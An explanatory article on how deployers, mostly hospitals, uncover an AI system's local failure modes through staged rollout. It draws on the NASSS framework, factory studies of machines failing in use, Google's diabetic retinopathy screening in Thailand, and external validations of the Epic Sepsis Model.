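# How Organizations Learn a New AI System's Failure Modes Before Scaling Its Use

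## Background: staged rollout, failure modes and implementation science

Before adopting an AI system, an organization can read the developer's accuracy figures, but those figures usually come from records, staff and routines elsewhere. The organization mostly has to find out for itself how the system will fail locally. Organizations commonly do this in steps. They try the system on old cases, then on live ones, then with a few users, and expand its use only if each step goes well enough. Most of the evidence on how this works comes from hospitals, because researchers have studied the adoption and abandonment of technology there for longer than almost anywhere else.

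The *deployer* is the organization that puts an AI system to use, as distinct from the developer or vendor that built it. A hospital that writes its own model is both at once. A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a system, or the people working with it, produces a wrong or harmful result under identifiable conditions. One missed diagnosis is an error. A habit of missing the diagnosis in patients on dialysis is a failure mode, and a deployer that knows about it can do something, such as switching the system off for those patients. *Staged rollout* means introducing a system in steps of growing reach or autonomy, with a decision between steps. The usual order is:

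1. Local validation: the deployer measures the system's accuracy on its own past cases, where it already knows the outcomes.
2. Silent trial, or shadow mode: the system runs on live cases, but the people who make decisions do not see its output.
3. Limited live use: a few wards or teams see the output and act on it, and a person reviews the results.
4. Counting and reporting: during live use the deployer tallies errors and near misses (errors that could have caused harm but did none), and staff report what they notice.
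5. Expansion decision: someone records a choice to expand, hold, change or stop.
6. Monitoring after expansion, and withdrawal if the system no longer earns its place.

*Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) reports van Dyk's observation that the main concerns about remote-care services change as the services expand. With a prototype, people mostly worry about whether it works and whether anyone can operate it. In a small pilot, they worry about whether staff will accept it. At wider local rollout, the problems are money and organization, since research grants run out and the service needs a regular budget. National rollout raises issues of regulation, standards and security. Success at one stage therefore settles only some of the questions that will arise at the next.

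### Four kinds of failure

- Wrong output: an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) stays off for a patient who has it.
- Poor fit with the work: the alert is correct, but it appears on a screen that the nurse opens only at the end of the shift.
- Misplaced reliance by users: a doctor signs a machine-drafted note without noticing that it lists a drug the patient never took.
- Change over time: the laboratory switches to a new blood test, and risk scores that depended on the old one creep upward.

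Researchers call the doctor's mistake *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. They call the laboratory problem *drift*, a change in a system's performance because its inputs, users or surroundings change. One kind of failure can lead to another. If alerts are wrong often enough, nurses stop reading them and miss the correct ones.

### Measuring wrong output

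Suppose a hospital runs an alert for a condition on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have it. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. At 80% sensitivity, it flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag. At 90% specificity, it does not flag 855 of the other 950 and raises false alerts on 95.

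| | Has the condition | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

So staff receive 135 alerts, and 40 of them are right. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 40/135, or about 30%. Many people find this surprisingly low for a system with "80%" and "90%" on its label. The reason is that patients without the condition outnumber the others nineteen to one, so a small error rate among them yields a lot of errors. In general:

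positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, depends on the hospital, not the software. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition, the same system produces 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so its positive predictive value falls to about 7%.

Percent correct is misleading here because a system that never raised an alert would be right for 950 of 1,000 patients, compared with 895 for the alert in the example.

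Many of these systems produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. To compare systems without fixing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC*, the chance that a system scores a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of a true case and a non-case, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the true case scores higher in about 40,400 of them. The AUROC measures ranking reasonably well, but it doesn't show how many false alerts a nurse will face on a night shift. It can also drop from one hospital to the next, as it did for the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely installed alert.

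### Implementation science

None of these measures would reveal that the alert was on a screen nobody opened. Problems like this are the subject of *implementation science*, the study of why interventions that work in trials fail in routine use. For example, Greenhalgh and colleagues cite a national audit in Norway, where three quarters of hospitals had adopted telehealth (care at a distance) in principle, but fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations in the participating specialties took place that way in 2013.

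Implementation science mostly produces theories, models and frameworks that explain what helps or hinders a new practice and guide people trying to introduce one. One of its firmer findings, according to *Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into Health Care Practice* (Gama, Tyskbo and colleagues, 2022), is that good health technologies rarely spread unless someone plans the change and carries it out. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* (Maw, Pandita and Burden, 2026) applies this lesson to language models, which many hospital doctors now use. It argues that the quality of implementation will determine how AI affects care, because electronic health records added to clinicians' workload and burnout where hospitals introduced them badly. The paper is a commentary, and its argument rests largely on the analogy with those records.

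### The NASSS framework

The framework that most closely addresses how adopted tools fail is NASSS (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). Greenhalgh and colleagues built it by reviewing the literature and following six technology programs in British health and social care for up to three years. In the literature, they found 28 earlier frameworks for introducing technology, few of which covered the illness in question or whether the technology was worth having in much detail. Their study of the six programs included more than 400 hours of observation and 165 interviews.

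The result is a set of questions in seven domains. The user rates the answers as simple (predictable, with few parts), complicated (many interacting parts) or complex (changing, unpredictable and hard to take apart). The two ends of the scale look roughly like this:

| Domain | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Condition or illness | Well understood, predictable | Poorly understood, unpredictable or high-risk |
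| Technology | Dependable, freestanding, easy to replace | Undependable, tied into other systems, exposed if the supplier leaves |
| Value proposition | Sound business case; safe, effective, affordable | Implausible business case; possibly unsafe, ineffective or unaffordable |
| Adopters (staff, patients, family carers) | No change in roles, nothing asked of patients | Threat to jobs or professional identity, difficult tasks for patients |
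| Organization | Good leadership, spare resources, no new routines | Severe pressure on resources, strong opponents, clashing routines |
| Wider context | Funding and rules already in place | Legal obstacles, professional bodies opposed |
| Adaptation over time | Staff reflect together and adjust | A rigid plan that discourages adjustment |

One of the six programs shows why the table lists technology as only one factor among several. Three clinics in the same British hospital trust used the same software, Skype, to offer patients video appointments. By the end of the study, the cancer surgery and young adult diabetes clinics held about a fifth of their follow-up appointments by video, while the clinic for diabetes in pregnancy had stopped offering them. Its patients had a high-risk condition and typically saw several clinicians across departments. They also kept their own paper notes at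 home, so the doctor on a video call could not read them.

The framework gives a deployer a rough risk profile. Programs that were merely complicated proved hard but not impossible to introduce, while those with complexity in several domains "rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed." This pattern comes mainly from the same six programs that shaped the framework. Greenhalgh and colleagues also tested it briefly on ten other programs, but they liken that test to a check of face validity. They make no firm predictions about which domain will turn out to be critical, and they intend the questions to guide conversations, not to serve as a checklist.

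Their other main observation seems more reliable, and it matters more for staged rollout. Planners tended to treat complex problems as simple or complicated ones that they could understand and control in advance. If some problems are unpredictable, planning won't remove them, and the deployer has to look for them while the system is in use. The seventh domain includes a question about how well the organization can detect and respond to critical events.

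Critics mostly find NASSS too loose. *The NASSS (Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread and Sustainability) framework use over time* (Shin, Hamovitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 studies that applied it. In 33 of them, researchers used the framework to explain a success or failure they already knew about, which is much easier than predicting one. The reviewers often found that one obstacle fit several domains. They also noted that the framework offers no remedies for the complexity it identifies. A companion tool does recommend next steps, but only four of the 57 studies used any part of it.

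It is less settled whether NASSS suits AI. Gama and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2020 and found just two formal frameworks for introducing AI into health care. They also found concerns that did not clearly fit NASSS, including dependence on input data, human oversight and effects on inequality. Alami, Lehoux and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems*, reached the opposite conclusion. They interviewed 29 people about 87 AI projects at a large Canadian hospital, only four of which had become part of regular services, and every theme fitted the existing seven domains. This may be weak evidence that NASSS suits AI, because domains as broad as "the organization" and "the wider context" can hold nearly anything. Other researchers have instead added finer questions within the domains. Yousefi Dahka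 and Koivumäki (2026), in *Bridging perspectives*, describe one such addition for clinical AI, about where in the course of care a tool delivers its output.

The NASSS framework is probably most useful early in a project. In *Applying the Non-adoption, Abandonment, Scale-up, Spread and Sustainability (NASSS) framework*, Branney, Marques and Norris (2024) recommend doing a full assessment while a project is still a grant application, and trying to simplify anything rated complicated or complex. A recent example of early use is *Workforce Perceptions of a Conceptual Hospital-at-Home Digital Twin*, on a planned computer model of patients receiving hospital care at home. The researchers rate the condition domain as complex because acutely ill people at home can be unpredictable and high-risk. Alongside the ratings, they list proposed actions and who should take them.

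### How many hospitals check

National surveys indicate roughly how often American hospitals take even the first step, local validation. The baseline is a study by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. It used 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis or a missed appointment. Of those users, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reported. So about four in ten hospitals used a predictive model and had checked its accuracy locally. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in a health system were more likely to have done so.

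Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analyzed the 2024 round in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. About 76% of hospitals used predictive models, including those whose models were outside the electronic record. Among hospitals with predictive models, 66% had evaluated most or all of them locally for accuracy and 53% for bias, and 53% monitored most or all of them after deployment. A third did none of these for most of their models. Among hospitals with models integrated into the record, the share that had evaluated most or all of them for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

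The newest figures cover hospitals' use of AI but not how they check it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports on 2,203 hospitals surveyed in 2025. About 69% used predictive AI, 77% used generative AI, which produces new text such as draft notes, and 81% used at least one. The share of hospitals using generative tools built into the electronic record rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

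All of these data are self-reported by one person per hospital, roughly half of hospitals respond, and a single quick test years ago could count as an evaluation. The measures in the worked example also work poorly for a drafted discharge summary, which can be mostly right but wrong in one line. Everson and colleagues expect some of the skills to transfer, but they describe the science of checking generative tools as still emerging. They also found that hospitals with thorough local evaluation of their predictive models were more likely to be planning to use generative AI the following year than to be using it already, so some of the early adopters had less practice at checking.

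## Why some failures appear only in use

A hospital that tests a model on its own past records learns how often the model is wrong on those records, but nothing about conditions the records leave out, such as a dark examination room or a slow internet connection. In the 1990s, Eric von Hippel and Marcie Tyre, two management researchers at MIT, studied why people in factories miss such things beforehand.

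### Twenty-seven problems with two machines

The main account is von Hippel and Tyre's *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (1995), which studied two machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own plants. Both helped attach chips to circuit boards. The solder paste profiler scanned each board with a laser to check the tiny dots of paste that would later become solder joints. The component placer, a robot arm with a camera, then set each chip down so that every metal leg rested on a dot. Separate engineering groups built the machines, and different factories used them first.

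By the time of the study, the profiler had been in use for 18 months and the placer for two years. Users had run into 27 problems that were serious enough to fix and whose causes were now known. Users or developers had known about five before installation and left them for later. The other 22 surprised both groups. Factory staff noticed all of these first, and typically told the developers that the machine failed under certain conditions and needed fixing.

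For each surprise, von Hippel and Tyre asked where the information that would have prevented it had been while the engineers were designing the machine.

| Where the information was during design | Profiler | Placer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the factory, but unknown to the designers | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Known to the designers, who did not see that it mattered | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Nowhere yet: the machine's users created it later | 1 | 4 | 5 |
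| Nowhere yet: other people in the factory created it later | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 22 |

The placer's problem with yellow circuit boards belongs in the first row. Its camera, which found metal patterns on the board's surface, worked well in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory. When the developers came to investigate, they found that the failures happened on light yellow boards. The sample boards that the factory had supplied during development happened to be green. Factory staff knew that colors varied but didn't realize this would interest the developers, who never thought to ask.

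The second row, the largest, includes a case where the designers had all the facts. They knew that boards would reach the placer dotted with solder paste, but they tested with adhesive tape because using solder in the laboratory would have meant complying with costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, chips slid sideways as the robot arm pressed them down, because the dabs of paste were mound-shaped and firm enough to push a chip aside if its legs landed on the slope.

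In the remaining seven cases, the information needed to predict the problem did not exist yet. For example, some months after the profiler arrived, engineers working on another part of the process slightly thinned the plastic film on top of the boards to get a more even coating of flux (a chemical that helps solder to bond). The profiler's measurements suddenly became unreliable. Its laser was supposed to reflect off the film, but more of the light now passed through and reflected off metal inside the board.

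Most of the late problems were less dramatic. They came from users who, after some practice, wanted something different from what they had first asked for. The placer's operators, for example, found that they constantly had to correct chip positions. They discovered a command several layers down in a menu that made this easier, and asked for a more convenient version of it.

### Interference finding

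All 22 discoveries came about through what von Hippel and Tyre call *interference finding*, which means bringing two complicated things together and noticing where they clash. They illustrate this with an example from the design theorist Christopher Alexander. To make a metal face perfectly flat, an engineer inks a flat steel block and rubs the face against it. The ink marks the high spots, and the engineer grinds them down and repeats the process until none remain. The engineer doesn't have to know in advance where the high spots are. Similarly, breakdowns reveal where a new machine clashes with the factory that uses it.

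There are too many possible clashes to list beforehand. A circuit board has a color, shape, weight, chemical composition, flexibility and so on, and the trouble in this case came from one particular shade of yellow. If a machine and a factory each have 200 properties that might matter, there are 40,000 pairs to consider, before counting problems that need three things to coincide.

The facts about the factory that matter also change as the design does. Board color became relevant only when the engineers decided to use a vision system, and yellow became a problem only when they chose a camera and lighting that couldn't pick out the metal against it. With a different camera, a survey of board colors would have been useless. After installation, other people keep changing the factory for their own reasons, and the designers are unlikely to predict those changes.

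Designers can still find some clashes early. Von Hippel and Tyre mention realistic simulation, fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes), parts with a record in the field, wider safety margins and engineers who have seen similar products fail. Designers of nuclear power plants spend a lot of money on these measures, while most others spend less and learn about problems from their users.

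### Why the clues are at the place of use

People can notice that a machine has failed without knowing why. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, reexamined the same 27 problems to see how the engineers found the causes. The engineers could understand only two of the problems without seeing them in person. They moved between laboratory and factory 61 times, driving two to three hours each time. They went mostly to look at the equipment, run tests and handle parts. Working out ideas in conversation was a significant part of only 13% of the visits.

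In one case the placer was drifting out of position. Over the phone, the engineer guessed that users were programming it wrongly, and they kept assuring him that they weren't. When he finally went to the factory, he saw immediately that two screws on the camera head had come loose. Anyone there could have checked the screws, but he hadn't known to ask about them and the users hadn't known that they mattered. As the engineer put it, "The problem is not whether the data exists, but what constitutes data." The users were watching the boards, where they noticed errors of a thousandth of an inch.

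One visit was not always enough. When the profiler also developed a drift, the engineer moved between the two sites seven times before she traced it to a worn coupling and replaced the part. The coupling had been in the factory all along and she already knew how to check it for wear, but she had no reason to suspect it until she had been through several rounds of tests.

This is a little discouraging for an organization that buys an AI system from outside. In the factories, the people who understood the machine worked for the same company and could drive to the site. A hospital's nurses may see signs that the software is failing, while the people who know what it assumes about its inputs work for a vendor and may never visit.

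### Eye screening in Thailand

One well-documented AI case comes from Thailand and involves diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google had built a deep learning system (software that learns patterns from large numbers of examples) that could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

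The system had also done well on local data. In a 2019 study of existing Thai photographs, it had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 95.6% for moderate or worse disease, according to a comparison table in Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened in the clinics. Over eight months, the researchers visited 11 clinics to observe and interview nurses, while a parallel study measured the system's accuracy. Many nurses had looked forward to the system. Several said that doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs, and they hoped its results would support those readings.

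When the system worked, it sped up referrals, but it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its developers had designed it to reject poor images for the sake of accuracy, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Nurses lost time retaking and editing pictures. The system also had to upload each photograph for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

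None of these problems was a wrong diagnosis. Sorting them into the factory classes requires guessing what Google's designers knew at the time. The bad light and slow connections seem to be like the yellow boards, because they were there before the system arrived and the nurses knew about them. The nurses may have had no reason to mention the lighting, since an experienced specialist can often make allowances for a dim photograph. The needless referrals are more like the adhesive tape. The team knew that the system would reject poor images and that rejection meant a referral, but apparently did not foresee how this would affect patients at a busy clinic.

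The early fieldwork has no clear counterpart to the thinner film. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, a later list of lessons from India and elsewhere, has a closer one. It mentions clinics that unexpectedly changed how they scheduled and educated patients once they had the tool, and warns that patients or surroundings may change after launch.

The referral problem had a fairly simple remedy. The team changed its protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records, and patients no longer got an automatic referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

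The system's accuracy held up in live use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system caught 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who read the same photographs, and its specificity was about equal to theirs. Commenting on these results in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) noted that slow internet and camera trouble still had no validated solutions.

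Years after the fieldwork in Thailand, the system was still rejecting many photographs, although the problem was by then well understood. Brant and colleagues checked a sample of 4,537 patients in India, where the system had by then screened more than 600,000. It classed 20.9% of photographs as ungradable, whereas specialists classed 13.1% that way. Among patients over 60, the system rejected about a third. Its sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%, but only for photographs clear enough to grade. The rejection rate is partly deliberate, because Google set a strict threshold to protect the accuracy of the diagnoses. Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle choose its own threshold. A looser one might lead to more wrong diagnoses.

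The system still spread. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports more than one million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia. Google staff wrote or co-wrote most of this evidence, including the unflattering parts.

### Could someone have just asked?

*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that the failures in Thailand were avoidable, because nurses and patients could have pointed out the problems if Google's researchers had studied the clinics' routines before deployment. This seems right for the lighting and the internet connections. Similarly, the people von Hippel and Tyre interviewed said the factory could easily have provided the missing information for the five factory problems where the designers lacked it.

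But they said so with hindsight. Beforehand, someone would have had to pick board color out of a very long list. The developers worked from whatever samples the factory gave them. If they had asked for the factory's oddest boards, they might well have received a yellow one without anyone having to guess that color mattered.

The factory figures are also limited because they cover only two machines, both in the same company and both eventually successful. The 22 surprises were not a random sample, and even if they had been, a 95% confidence interval for the share that arose after installation would run from about 16% to 53%. The evidence comes mainly from interviews after the fact with one engineer and one lead user per machine, although Tyre and von Hippel compared the two accounts and used logbooks and plant records to help them remember.

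The exact proportions therefore probably won't carry over to AI in hospitals. The classification should still apply, because it is nearly true by definition. The information needed to foresee a problem either exists before installation or doesn't, and if it exists, the designers either have it or don't.

More seriously, the study includes only problems that somebody noticed. An operator can see the spoiled board when a machine puts a chip in the wrong place, but when a model labels a diseased eye healthy, the result looks normal and the patient goes home. The Thai nurses could see rejected photographs and long queues. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues needed retina specialists to grade photographs independently to find out how much disease the system missed.

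### Asking, running and waiting

Staff can tell the deployer stable facts about their workplace, such as how dark the room is, how fast the connection is, or what happens to a patient when the test gives no result. The deployer should also question the vendor, especially about which inputs the system rejects and what it assumes about the rest. Asking on site helps because a visitor may notice things the staff find too ordinary to mention.

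The deployer can find other clashes only by running the system, because people don't recognize them even when all the facts are available. These clashes made up 10 of the 22 surprises in the factories. The test has to use real conditions, or it will repeat the mistake with the tape. A silent trial in the Thai clinics, with the results hidden from nurses, could have revealed the rejected photographs and the slow uploads. It would not have revealed the wasted journeys, because no patient would have made one. Clashes of this kind may appear soon, since most of those present from the start in the factories came up within a month of installation. Wrong answers that look normal will take longer to find, unless someone checks them against an independent reading.

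Some failures can't be found early because their causes, such as a new habit among users or a change in equipment or patients that produces drift, don't exist yet. But somebody usually knows about the change when it happens. The engineers who thinned the film knew what they had done but had no reason to think of the profiler. A deployer that keeps a list of what each AI system depends on can check the list before replacing a camera or a laboratory test.

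## Testing before anyone acts on the output

An organization can learn a good deal about an AI system before its output reaches anyone who might act on it, first through local validation and then through a silent trial. The accuracy figures from both tests depend heavily on how the testers set up the test, as well as on the system itself.

The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals, released it in 2018. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital sets its own threshold.

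### Four choices in a test on past records

To validate a model like this one, a hospital collects several months of past admissions and feeds the model only what staff had entered by each point in the stay. It then compares the scores with what happened to the patients. Someone first has to decide:

- what counts as sepsis, and when it began (the outcome definition);
- whether to grade the model once per patient or once per score (the unit);
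- which score sets off an alert (the threshold);
- how soon after an alert sepsis must begin for the alert to count as correct (the time window).

A vendor has already made most of these choices when it quotes a single AUROC, and a hospital that makes them differently may get a very different figure from the same software.

### Version 1 at Michigan Medicine

Epic built version 1 on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic's own tests gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and got 0.63. They set the alert at a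 score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The counts work out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, so an alert might have helped the other 183.

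The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from the outcome definition, as Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, and the test might count that as a successful prediction. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic had measured something hospitals don't much need, since they already know about the patients they are treating,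 but he did not think it had made an error in its analysis.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kamran and colleagues that suggests how much the timing matters. When they kept only the scores from before treatment, version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

Epic disputed the Michigan findings in a statement that Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and that doctors and ward nurses would want a higher one. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that in the Michigan example the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise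 have missed.

A higher threshold would have made the model miss even more cases and left the AUROC at 0.63, so the point about the threshold is correct but doesn't help much. The 183 patients are a better argument. Finding them would have taken 6,971 alerts, or about 38 per patient, which a hospital could reasonably consider worthwhile if checking an alert takes a minute and nurses keep reading them. Staff can calculate the number of alerts per patient from past records, but they can't use those records to determine whether nurses will keep reading the alerts.

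### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. Unlike version 1, it is built from many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records, which partly addresses the complaint about tuning. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) at four health systems just after each had switched to a locally tuned version 2. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

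| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1, which the hospitals kept running in the background for comparison, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But four out of five of version 2's alerts at MetroHealth were wrong, even with an AUROC of 0.92. Oregon had a lower AUROC but a higher positive predictive value, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

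The thresholds also differ a lot. Michigan would presumably have caught far fewer than 60% of cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. Each site had tuned its own copy of the model, so a score of 30 does not mean the same thing at Emory as at Michigan.

The bottom row of the table is easy to overlook. In the first hour after a patient arrives, version 2 is unreliable until the laboratory returns a blood count, and Epic advises ignoring its scores until then. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed, as they would be in practice, lowers the share of sepsis cases the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

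The model did better at sites where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worse at the two referral centers, where patients had more complicated illnesses and often developed sepsis later in their stay. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported a similar pattern for version 1, which did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The mix of visits may also have contributed to the differences between sites. At Emory and MetroHealth the typical encounter lasted about five hours, so many of the patients without sepsis probably had minor problems and were easy to rank below someone seriously ill.

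### What counts as sepsis, and who counts as a patient

Dutta and colleagues directly tested the effect of the outcome definition. They ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in New England, and evaluated the same scores against three definitions that American hospitals use for different purposes. Sepsis-3 is common in research, and Epic used it to train the model. SEP-1 is the basis of hospital quality reporting to Medicare. The CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis across the population.

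| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The positive predictive values are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alerts. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC, while Sepsis-3 gives the largest share of correct alerts, partly because it counts more patients as having sepsis. A hospital that bought the model to improve its Medicare quality scores would want the SEP-1 row, because it couldn't use a vendor's Sepsis-3 figure to predict how well the model would work for that purpose.

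The choice of patients matters at least as much. About 68% of these encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those met the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants help with patients on its wards.

### Grading patients or grading scores

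A patient who stays for two days gets 192 scores. Most published tests grade at the patient level, which means they keep only one of these scores, usually the highest, and check whether it crossed the threshold before sepsis began. But a nurse receives alerts one at a time and must decide at each one whether the patient is getting sick now. Grading at the prediction level treats each score as a separate forecast, for example that sepsis will begin within eight hours.

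*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model at both levels on the same 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 at the patient level and 0.62 at the prediction level. At a threshold of 25, there were about six false alerts for every correct one at the patient level and 24 at the prediction level.

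Part of the difference comes from how the patient-level method picks its scores. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before it began and ignored any false alarm on an earlier day. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, so the model had few chances to raise a false alert. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the resulting AUROC doesn't correspond to any decision a clinician makes, because nobody knows at the time which eight hours precede sepsis.

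They also tried muting, a common remedy for too many alerts, in which one alert silences further alerts about the same patient for eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and muting then blocks the alert that would have come at the right time.

The drop from 0.86 to 0.62 is probably larger than many hospitals would find. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 at the prediction level with an eight-hour window, and Wong, Currey and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour one. Tufts used Epic's general version of the model without local tuning. Its researchers also calculated accuracy separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results, so the score excluded any accuracy the model gained from new arrivals being at higher risk than patients on their third day.

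Grading a model on its highest score for each patient doesn't always make it look better. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) applied a different sepsis model to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. Grading every hourly score gave an AUROC of 0.67, and grading the highest score gave about the same. Grading a single score from six hours before onset gave 0.61. They point out that longer stays produce higher maximum scores by chance, so using the highest score raises the model's measured performance when patients without sepsis leave early and lowers it when they stay longer. The model had scored 0.84 on the American data it came from. Some of the drop may be due to how sepsis was defined, since the Berlin records lacked the laboratory cultures that normally help to identify an infection.

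### The time window and the number of alerts

In Michigan's results for version 2, the same alerts look more or less accurate depending on the time window. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis begins within four hours, staff would have to check 69 alerts to find one case. They would check 35 with a 12-hour window, and 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counts. The four-hour window suits a nurse who has to go to the bedside immediately, while a longer one suits a team that keeps a watch list.

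The threshold then determines how much work the alerts create. Sepsis Watch, for example, is a model that Duke University built on its own patients and has used since November 2018. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it without retraining on 205,005 visits to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, so the model still ranked patients well at a different health system. Several of the researchers worked at Duke, and the team used Duke's definition of sepsis, which removes one common reason for performance to drop at a new site.

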